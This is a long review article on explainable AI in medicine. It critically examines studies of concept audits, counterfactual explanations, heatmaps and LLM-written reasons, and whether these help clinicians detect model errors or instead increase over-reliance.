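Nobody can check whether the audit was right, because nobody knows exactly what the five classifiers had learned. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on classifiers that they had trained to detect one known feature. Their image generator has seven controls, one for each item on a checklist that dermatologists use, such as pigmentation or blood vessels. The auditor increases one control and measures how much the classifier's score changes.

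Rahman and colleagues' first attempt failed by the rule they had set in advance. A classifier trained to detect the blue-white veil responded much more to the dials for blood vessels and pigmentation than to the dial for the veil. The audit was probably right. Veils were so rare that the "high-veil" training images differed from the others much more in their blood vessels than in their veils, and the classifier had learned the larger difference. The researchers then paired training images that differed in one feature and matched closely on the rest. After this change, the audit identified the right feature for all 16 classifiers, and for another 12 whose labels came from a second model. A rival method, which looks for a direction inside the network that corresponds to each feature, identified the right feature for 11 of the first 16.

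The dials did not separate the features cleanly, a weakness that the red dot could not reveal. Turning up pigmentation strengthened the veil by 7.2 standard deviations, but pigmentation itself by only 3.2.

In the audit of real melanoma classifiers, the pigmentation dial raised the scores of all 15 trained on one dataset and all six trained on another. The average rise for the 15 was 3.12 in log-odds, enough to raise a probability from 10% to about 72%. Changing colour alone also changed the scores. Both results agree with the findings of DeGrave and colleagues.

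They also audited 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels, which could not have learned anything real about melanoma. Eleven of these responded more to pigmentation than to any of the other main dials, though on average only about a quarter as strongly as the real classifiers. Darker pigment came first for all five classifiers in the earlier audit, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because it might also have come first for a classifier that had learned nothing.

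### Who could use the findings

Developers have the most to gain from these audits because they can retrain the classifier. A developer who learns that pink light lowers the score could retrain it on photographs with randomly shifted colours, then repeat the colour test to see whether the problem has gone. Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist on the team, gives hair as another example in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024). If many of the melanomas in the training data were on hairy skin, the classifier might have linked the two, and an audit would let the developer correct this before any patient used the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues showed that experts can find likely faults, but they did not repair any of the classifiers, so they did not show that the repairs work.

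Regulators could check that a developer's test images cover the cameras, lighting and skin tones found where the classifier will be used. As of February 2024, according to Stanford HAI, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any image-based classifier for dermatology, but many were available in app stores. People who use these apps at home can do little with an audit except distrust the advertised accuracy. Doctors might learn new warning signs from an audit, but it doesn't show them whether to believe the score for a particular patient, and DeGrave says that using audits this way would need separate studies.

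### Realistic images and close ones

Newer generators produce much more convincing pictures. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, edited photographs of the retina to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes). Ten experts tried to pick out the generated photograph from sets of three and succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With an older method, ophthalmologists succeeded 90.4% of the time. Experts could still recognise generated OCT scans, which show a cross-section of the retina, more often than chance.

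In a second test, five ophthalmologists looked for diabetic retinopathy and correctly judged 81% of real photographs and 78% of generated ones. This suggests that the edits show recognisable disease, but the researchers had chosen generated images that more than five people had already mistaken for real.

A realistic image may still be a poor explanation. When Ilanchezian and colleagues guided the generator with only the classifier they wanted to explain, the signs of disease were barely visible. They got clear signs by adding guidance from a second, less accurate classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, so the finished image partly reflects a model other than the one being explained. That matters less for the uses they propose, training clinicians and educating patients. Realism also brings a risk of fraud. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized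 chest radiographs* warns that someone could turn a normal X-ray into a convincing picture of disease to support an insurance claim.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using generators at all, because that means explaining one black box with another. Their method starts from an image that the classifier calls healthy and finds the most similar image that it calls diseased. An earlier analysis has found the smallest set of pixels that accounts for the diseased classification. The algorithm shifts the pixels in a small patch of the healthy image step by step towards the values of those pixels, and tries a larger patch if the classifier's decision doesn't change.

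This method changed the decision for 85% of 560 brain scans while keeping each image within a set distance of the original. With a looser limit, it changed the decision for 67% of 277 skin images. The generators it was compared with did worse at those distances, though some did better on skin images when larger changes were allowed. One generator also turned different images into very similar ones, which supports the criticism that generators add patterns of their own.

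The drawback is that the patch need not look like anything medical. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to expose whatever the classifier responds to, however odd. But a dermatologist may have no term for a slightly discoloured rectangle. The method would also probably miss a tint across the whole photograph, because it edits only one patch. The researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

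### Edited case descriptions

Language models that answer medical questions can write their own counterfactuals, and anyone can check these by giving the edited case back to the model. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested six models this way on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After a model answered, they named another option and asked the model for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. The model then answered the changed case.

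One question was about the first dose of a blood thinner for a man weighing 50 kilograms. The model changed his weight to 100 kilograms, and its answer correctly doubled from 1,500 to 3,000 units. But only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid, meaning that the change was small and plausible and moved the answer to the named option. In 385 of the failures, the answer did not move to that option. For instance, a model changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman, which made no difference to the biopsy finding in question. A doctor who asked one of these models what would change its answer would often get a false reply.

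Accuracy poorly predicted whether a model could produce valid counterfactuals. MedGemma 27B answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly and produced valid counterfactuals in 63.3% of cases, while a version of DeepSeek R1 answered 81.6% correctly but produced them in only 10.0%. None of the six models is among the strongest current ones, which may do better.

The test was also harsher than necessary, because the named option was the first one that differed from the model's answer, and for some questions no small change could make that option correct. No clinician checked the results. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, judged the plausibility of most of the changes, including its own.

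Purkayastha and colleagues also added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex and left the rest of the case as it was. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). However, the rates they give for the six models average 36%, and they don't explain the difference. Some of the edited cases contradicted themselves, such as one that introduced a 25-year-old woman as a 45-year-old white man. The models' output is also partly random, so some answers might have changed if the researchers had asked again. Without a baseline like Manalu and colleagues' harmless paraphrases, the 20.3% doesn't show how many of the changes were due to race or sex.

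## Stroke therapists shown counterfactuals

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, asked people to decide whether to accept a model's output for a particular patient. The medical students who tried DECE and the dermatologists who audited skin-cancer classifiers didn't have to make that decision. Seven therapists, with an average of nearly 13 years in stroke rehabilitation, and ten university students with no such experience rated stroke survivors' arm movements with help from a model. Both groups accepted fewer of the model's mistakes when they saw counterfactuals as well as the features that mattered most. But the therapists also rejected more of its correct ratings, so the counterfactuals may have made them more doubtful without making them better at recognising errors.

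### What the participants saw

In each video, a stroke survivor raised a hand to the mouth as if drinking. Participants rated range of motion (how close the wrist came to the mouth) and compensation (whether the patient used other joints to help, such as by leaning back). The model was a small neural network trained on data from 300 videos of 15 survivors. Its inputs were joint angles and distances calculated from a depth-sensing camera.

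Lee and Chew measure the performance of both the model and the participants with the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of movements rated as limited that really are limited. Recall, $R$, is the share of limited movements that the rater finds. If a rater finds eight of ten limited movements but also calls four normal movements limited, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. One expert therapist's ratings served as the correct answers. On survivors it had not trained on, the model scored 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation.

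Everyone rated eight cases with each of two displays. They first watched the video and rated it on their own, then opened a second tab with the model's rating and an explanation, and gave a final rating. Both displays showed the three features that most influenced the model's rating. Lee and Chew found these with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. A chart compared the features' values for the patient's affected and unaffected arms.

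One display also had counterfactuals, which Lee and Chew generated with DiCE and presented as text. In their example, the model had given a movement the top score for range of motion. The score would have dropped to zero if two features had been lower, with the largest sideways lift of the shoulder at 0.65 and the range of the elbow's bend at 0.19. DiCE could change only the three features already on the chart, so the text added how far they would have to move to change the score. Lee and Chew expected counterfactuals to help because they make people consider a different answer, whereas a list of features mostly gives people evidence for the model's answer.

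### What the 21% counts

Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%. That figure is a net gain of 29 correct decisions out of 136. The separate counts, which compare the counterfactual display with the features-only display, are more informative.

| | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Additional wrong outputs rejected | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Additional right outputs rejected | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
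| Net gain in correct decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 |

The reduction in over-reliance itself was larger than 21%, because together the participants accepted 39 fewer of the 85 wrong outputs. But the therapists' extra rejections were split almost equally between wrong and right outputs, as one would expect if they had simply become more suspicious. The laypeople were more selective. It would be odd if counterfactuals helped students more than experienced therapists to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and with so few participants the difference may be due to chance.

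Suspicion helped because Lee and Chew had chosen cases on which the model was wrong five times out of eight. If the model were right 90% of the time and people's behaviour changed by the same percentages, the therapists would catch three more errors per 100 outputs but reject 26 more correct ratings. The laypeople would catch six more errors but reject 12 more correct ratings. The therapists would benefit only if the model were wrong in at least 48% of cases, and the laypeople only if it were wrong in at least 19%. People would probably be less suspicious of a model that was usually right, so this calculation may exaggerate the harm. Even so, the 21% can't be assumed to hold in ordinary use.

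### Better judgement or more doubt

The F1 scores compare each person's final ratings with the ratings they had given alone. When the model was wrong, therapists' scores fell by 8.6 points (out of 100) with the features display and by 2.8 with counterfactuals. Laypeople's scores fell by 18.0 and 14.0. Wrong outputs therefore lowered scores less with counterfactuals, but both groups still did worse on those cases than they had alone.

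These F1 scores are hard to reconcile with the counts. Laypeople rejected 56% more of the wrong outputs when they had counterfactuals, yet their loss in F1 was only four points smaller. F1 differs from the share of correct decisions, but a mismatch this large suggests that their first ratings, before they saw any explanation, were already better in the counterfactual condition. If so, much of the difference in the counts did not come from the explanations.

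When the model was wrong, participants agreed with each other more after seeing its rating with the features display, presumably because more of them adopted the same mistake. With counterfactuals, agreement fell by about 8 points among therapists and 15 among laypeople. If the counterfactuals had helped people find the correct rating, agreement should have risen.

Participants also rated their trust in the system, which averaged 73.78 out of 100 with features and 45.20 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower figure better calibrated, since the model was right in 37.5% of the cases. But they asked participants how far they could trust the system, not how often it was right. The model also did much better than 37.5% on the full set of videos, where the higher figure might have been closer to its accuracy. A second experiment with mostly correct outputs would help settle this.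 If trust stayed near 45, it would mean that counterfactuals lower trust however good the model is.

Decisions took 75 seconds on average with the counterfactual display instead of 57, and 70 instead of 49 for therapists. People found it less useful, more frustrating and more effortful, though they were about evenly split over which display they preferred. The extra time may also have caused the result. Perhaps any added text that made people pause would have led them to reject more outputs, and the experiment had no display with neutral text of the same length to rule this out.

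The sample is very small for such a noisy measure. The therapists' net gain was five decisions, and each therapist made eight with each display, so one person's change of approach could have produced the whole gain. Every therapist used both displays, in random order. The order could affect the results, because someone who has just seen five wrong outputs has good reason to be wary of the next eight. Randomizing the order protects against this in a large group, but seven therapists can't be divided equally between two orders.

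The experiment measured whether people noticed errors and whether they corrected them in their final rating. It didn't measure whether they could predict what the model would do, the third of the abilities that make up informed oversight.

### Predicting the model's output

Other researchers have tested whether people can predict a system's output, mostly with participants who had no medical training. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) showed 118 people chest X-rays and asked them to predict whether a classifier would detect pneumonia. One group saw generated counterfactual images. Two other groups saw saliency maps from LIME, which highlights whole patches of the image, or LRP, which scores individual pixels. All participants could use a slider to fade from the original X-ray to the explanation. The classifier was wrong on six of the 12 X-rays, so knowing how to read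 an X-ray would not have been enough to predict its output.

The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's output much more accurately, by about one and a half standard deviations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes the study as the most rigorous it covers. But the prediction task had a serious flaw, because the explanation stayed on screen while people made their predictions, and a counterfactual is supposed to show the opposite class. If moving the slider made the lungs cloudier, the classifier had almost certainly called the original healthy. Anyone who worked this out could answer nearly every question without knowing what the classifier responded to, which isn't possible with a saliency map.

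Participants' descriptions of the classifier's reasoning are better evidence. When asked afterwards, the counterfactual group was more likely to mention cloudiness in the lungs, while the other groups often named organs or regions, such as the abdomen. Mertes and colleagues counted cloudiness as the correct answer because the classifier had been trained on images labelled for it. Trust was again a poor indicator of understanding, since the LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group did but predicted its decisions far less well.

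The edits in these images were deliberately strong, which may have helped. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues asked people to explain a classifier's mistakes on handwritten digits and doodles by editing the pictures. People made larger changes than the algorithms did, and their results looked more like typical members of the other class. Mertes and colleagues warn that experts might find such strong edits exaggerated.

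Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, removed the shortcut by testing people without explanations. Their 127 participants learned about an imaginary app that judges whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. In training, they made 40 predictions and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. A second group also saw a cause ("because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw only the answer. Everyone then made 40 more predictions with no answers or explanations.

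Across both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it amounted to about two questions in 40. People rated counterfactuals as more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations, although the two were about equally useful for prediction.

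Participants in every group predicted better from features with two values, such as whether the person's stomach was full or empty, than from weight or drinking time. The counterfactuals in the stroke experiment were measurements like joint angles, so a therapist may find "if the patient had not leaned back" much easier to use than a change in shoulder angle to 0.65.

An experiment on diabetes found even less benefit. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2020) asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine having type 1 diabetes and using a system that advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw rules much like counterfactuals, which gave, for example, the temperature at which the advice would have been different. Another saw two similar past situations with different advice, and a third saw no explanation. Participants then predicted the system's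 advice in 30 new situations without seeing explanations. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved their predictions.

The rules did help people identify which factor had decided the advice. People who had seen them also felt they understood the system better than people given no explanation did, but across all participants this feeling had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−0.007). The advice may have been too easy to guess, since even people without explanations identified the deciding factor nearly 70% of the time.

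Counterfactuals improved people's predictions a lot when people could see them while answering, but little or not at all in the two experiments that removed them first. The OCTET volunteers also predicted without explanations in view and benefited much more, but their classifier had a planted fault.

### Explanations that make people follow advice

In a second experiment with 45 new participants, van der Waa and colleagues measured whether people noticed errors and made correct decisions. This time the advice was wrong in a third of cases, and during training participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. They then made 30 decisions while viewing the advice and any explanation that came with it. Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often than people who saw no explanation, even when the advice was wrong. Neither kind significantly increased the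 number of correct decisions.

This result looks like the opposite of the one with the stroke therapists, but the comparisons differ. Van der Waa and colleagues compared explanations with no explanation, while Lee and Chew compared counterfactuals plus features with features alone. Both results would make sense if any explanation makes people more willing to accept an output and counterfactuals partly offset the effect of a feature list. Lee and Chew's experiment can't confirm this because it never showed participants the model's rating without an explanation.

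The error rates also affect whether accepting or rejecting more advice raises a person's score. Following more of the advice without thinking will usually help when two thirds of it is right, whereas rejecting more of the outputs without thinking will help when five of eight are wrong. An experiment that used the same explanations at several error rates could distinguish good judgement from a general tendency to accept or reject.

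### What clinicians say they want

Recent work with clinicians has mostly recorded their opinions. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For five patients, each clinician saw the features that contributed most to the prediction, a counterfactual and an if-then rule. The clinicians rated, from −2 to 2, how much each explanation increased their trust and understanding.

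| | Important features | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Average changes to the clinician's own ranking of features | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Brown and colleagues recommend that developers put important features first and supplement them with the other types of explanation. The survey is a reasonable guide to what clinicians like, but it measured none of the three oversight abilities. The model classified all five patients as high-risk, and an expert had checked that they looked high-risk, so there were no false alarms to reject. The changes in ranking show that explanations influenced the clinicians, but not whether the new rankings were better. In the stroke experiment, people also rated the features display as more useful and trustworthy, but they accepted more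 of the model's mistakes when they used it.

Chatbots are a newer way to present counterfactuals. In *Show Me How* (2025), people without expertise could discuss counterfactuals with a chatbot. Novices seemed inclined to rely on it too much, while people who knew about the weaknesses of language models were more cautious. However, the study did not measure over-reliance directly.

The extra effort might be easier to justify if people saw counterfactuals only when they needed them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, a related aid that gives people reasons to doubt the system's answer. Showing them only when a person's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and made final decisions more accurate. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than with none. Lee and Chew's participants saw counterfactuals with all eight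 cases, and a therapist with a full day of patients might soon stop reading them.

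## Doctors shown heatmaps and written reasons

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), at the University of Michigan, tested whether heatmaps would protect clinicians from a biased model. Their randomised experiment had 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states, compared with seven therapists in Lee and Chew's stroke experiment. The heatmaps made little difference. The biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without them and by 9.1 with them.

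Each clinician read descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely three causes were: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, they saw the first two cases without a model's predictions, the next six with them, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap on the X-ray whenever they saw predictions.

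Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a biased one. One biased model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a BMI of 30 or more, according to a copy of the trial registration on Syfrah. Another always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Clinicians working without a model were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives their accuracy when working with a model.

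| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Heatmaps added about two points with both the sound model and the biased one. They should have added much more with the biased model if they helped people tell the two apart. The gain with the biased model could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may have undone none of the harm caused by the biased model, or up to about two thirds of it.

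The result is striking because the heatmaps showed the fault. The team made the biased pneumonia model by training a network to predict age and presenting its output as a likelihood of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the model's heatmaps, for a patient who did not have pneumonia. The bright areas cover the bones, which become less dense with age, and not the lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. A heatmap should be best at exposing this kind of fault, because the model relied on a specific part of the image, as a driving network did when a dashboard light misled it.

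One reason may be that the clinicians didn't know what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of them were unaware that a model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. A bias about age is also hard to recognise from three patients, seen one at a time. Somebody who compared hundreds of heatmaps would notice that the model kept highlighting bones and finding pneumonia in old people.

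### What 51 imaging studies measured

Most researchers studying explanations for medical images have asked easier questions. The May 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies, 37 of which used heatmaps or similar displays of what influenced the model. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
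|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Safety" here means whether explanations reduce over-reliance. The six studies that tested this had only 86 clinicians in total, and two found harm. In one, ten clinicians went along with the model 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had chosen because the model was wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

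The figures for understanding are mostly ratings, and the review describes a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often understood the explanations less well than they thought. The figures for diagnostic decisions also make explanations look more helpful than they are, because some of the studies attribute the model's effect to its explanations. For example, the review counts a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans as positive. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the neurosurgeons made to their answers in response to the maps were mistakes.

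Only four of the studies took place in or close to real clinical work. In one, an emergency department gave 45 physicians a model's readings of chest X-rays for COVID-19, with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. The heatmaps therefore misled no one, but neither they nor the model helped. Another of the four, at three medical centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis, so the first result may not be typical.

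The review itself has weaknesses. Its largest sample is the 118 people in Mertes and colleagues' X-ray experiment, whom it counts among its 861 clinicians although they were not medical experts. That experiment is also the review's strongest evidence that counterfactuals work better than heatmaps, but the counterfactuals in it largely revealed the answer. The review must also have missed Jabbour and colleagues' trial, which was larger than any study it includes. It rates about 60% of its studies as having a high risk of bias, often because they tested fewer than ten clinicians.

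In a larger experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with added numbers reduced over-reliance, which agrees with the Michigan result. This experiment did not qualify because its researchers designed the explanations by hand.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations made clinicians more accurate, but all the advice they received was correct, so the study could not detect over-reliance. Anything that made clinicians more likely to follow the advice would have looked like an improvement.

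A heatmap can make people's diagnoses less accurate. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues showed 94 radiographers and students X-rays of arms and hands, then a heatmap, then the model's diagnosis. On X-rays with an injury or disease, accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after the heatmap and rose to 72% after the diagnosis. A heatmap without a diagnosis may confuse people because it shows which areas influenced the model's diagnosis but not whether they counted for or against a fracture. The experiment is a weak guide to hospital work because many participants used their phones, and accuracy across all the X-rays was only about 50% before any feedback.

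### Reasons written for a diagnosis

Many current models can produce written reasons, which doctors find much easier to read than heatmaps. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these reasons help. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the model's suggested finding alone, with a heatmap, with a written reason, and with both. The model was right 70% of the time.

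Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, separately from whether the model's finding was right. A written reason might accurately describe a shadow at the base of the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

The four displays led to about the same accuracy across all the X-rays, but they differed when the model was wrong. Participants were then 6.2 points less accurate with only a written reason than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. The most misleading reasons were largely correct ones attached to a wrong finding, which made people about 10% more likely to agree with the model than no explanation did. The accurate details seem to have made the wrong finding more believable.

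People nevertheless ranked written reasons as the best display and heatmaps as the worst. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons, although the same network produced all the findings.

This preference is worrying because the network chose the finding first, and a text generator trained on radiologists' reports then wrote a reason for it in their style, so the reason could not have led to the finding. If the network had chosen a different disease, the generator would have written a reason for that one. The driving models that write about a path they have already chosen have the same problem, but researchers had to edit the text to discover it there.

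Doctors benefited most from seeing heatmaps and text together when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. In those cases, their accuracy was 7.1 points higher than with text alone. A hospital can't use this result as a rule for when to show both, because nobody knows in advance which advice is wrong.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases of varying difficulty, each with CT or MRI scans. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis.

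Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. Part of the 7.2-point difference probably arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a short answer (75%). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every form or wrong in every form, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. The radiologists' accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. In a different analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists still did better with the reasoning.

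They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Their figures for how often radiologists adopted its diagnosis don't support this very well. (The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

| | Short answer | Step by step | List of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 91–94% | 75–88% |
| Adopted a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 30% | 63–80% |

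Radiologists adopted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the short answer, so the reasoning did not make them better at detecting errors. It seems to have helped mainly by making them more willing to accept correct diagnoses, which is a real benefit, especially since GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

Radiologists given the list of five diagnoses did much worse, which is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. This might explain why they chose something from the list, but not why they so often chose the first item.

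Written reasons increased over-reliance in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, but in this one they did not increase it compared with a short answer. The radiologists' greater expertise may have protected them from over-reliance. The explanations also differed. Step-by-step reasoning gives a reader more places to notice a mistake than a sentence or two written to fit a finding.

### Explanations edited to agree with doctors

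If wrong diagnoses with convincing reasons are dangerous, so is any method that makes reasons more convincing without changing the model. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, explain a network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Their method changes some of the patient's data, records how the recommended dose responds, and looks for a set of contributions $\alpha$, one for each feature or pair of features, that fits those responses. It also penalises contributions that contradict medical knowledge. In outline, it minimises

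$$L(\alpha)=\text{misfit}(\alpha)+\sum_k\lambda_k\,C_k(\alpha)$$

The first term measures how poorly the contributions reproduce the network's behaviour. Each $C_k$ is the penalty for breaking one medical rule, and $\lambda_k$ sets the weight of that rule. For example, one rule is that a rise in blood glucose should not count as a reason to give less insulin.

With the rules added, the share of explanation items that experts judged entirely correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the rules changed only the explanations, and the network still recommended the same doses. If the network wrongly lowered the dose when glucose rose, the unconstrained method might reveal this. The constrained method would push glucose's contribution towards zero or reverse its sign, and the doctor would see a sensible explanation for a dose based on faulty reasoning. The rules can therefore hide the network's errors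 as well as remove the explanation method's errors, and experts who rate how medically correct an explanation is cannot tell which has happened.

Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with the network's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. Their average error fell from 1.14 units of insulin to 1.01 and then 0.89. The second drop was not statistically significant, and everyone took the steps in the same order with the same patients, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Confidence rose at each step, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10. Senior clinicians became more confident even though their accuracy hardly changed.

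For ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones by shuffling which contribution was assigned to each feature. This reduced the benefit of the explanations and sometimes made them harmful, most of all for clinicians with one to three years of experience. The result shows that the clinicians were reading the explanations and that the content mattered. The amount of harm is harder to judge because the measure of benefit combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A doctor who kept the right dose but sensibly became less sure of the system after reading a faulty explanation may have lowered the score.

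### Unsafe doses in intensive care

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a harder test because doctors often disagree about how to treat it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. For some patients, the doctors saw only the patient's data. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI system, or that suggested dose with a list of the features that had most influenced it.

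The AI's suggestion moved the average fluid prescription by 90 ml an hour without an explanation and by 85 with one. The shift for the blood-pressure drug was the same with or without an explanation. How useful doctors said the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the explained advice. Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the experiment measured the AI's influence on prescriptions, not their accuracy. A list of features is a very basic explanation, and some doctors commented that the features made no physiological sense. An explanation that adds no overall influence could still help if it made doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, but this experiment didn't separate good advice from bad.

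The same team did so in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians each treated six patients. They chose their own doses before seeing the AI's recommendation and four kinds of explanation on a screen. Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses that the researchers had made up.

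Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically. The figure is 92% if it includes the cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They rarely gave way when the nurse argued for the unsafe dose. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which would matter if the system's doses were better than their own.

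These physicians were much better at catching bad advice than the clinicians in Michigan, but the explanations may have contributed little. A physician who has just decided on a small dose will notice a recommendation for a huge one. A moderate error, or a bias that looks reasonable for each patient, would be much less obvious. All the physicians saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show how many unsafe doses they would have caught without them.

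*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses had worked. The physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but that difference could be due to chance. The 2026 review cites this as showing that physicians do not pay more attention to explanations when advice is unsafe. The study had too few physicians to show that, and its best estimate is an increase of about a quarter. Fixation counts also don't measure whether someone understood what they read. As in the earlier experiment, ratings of usefulness were a poor guide, because the explanations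 that physicians rated highly were not the ones they looked at most.

### Validation before explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam predicted much of this before most of these experiments took place. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), they argue that current methods are unlikely to earn clinicians' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when the decisions concern individual patients, and that an explanation of a single prediction may give false reassurance. They recommend that developers prioritise thorough validation instead, by measuring how often the model is right on patients who were not in its training data, including patients from other hospitals.

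A heatmap of a lung or a mole gives doctors false reassurance because it doesn't show which feature the model used. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will naturally assume the feature was a sign of infection, when it could have been a texture produced by one brand of X-ray machine. Some saliency methods produce similar maps even after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic et al., 2021) warns against requiring after-the-fact explanations for medical models. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", as quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

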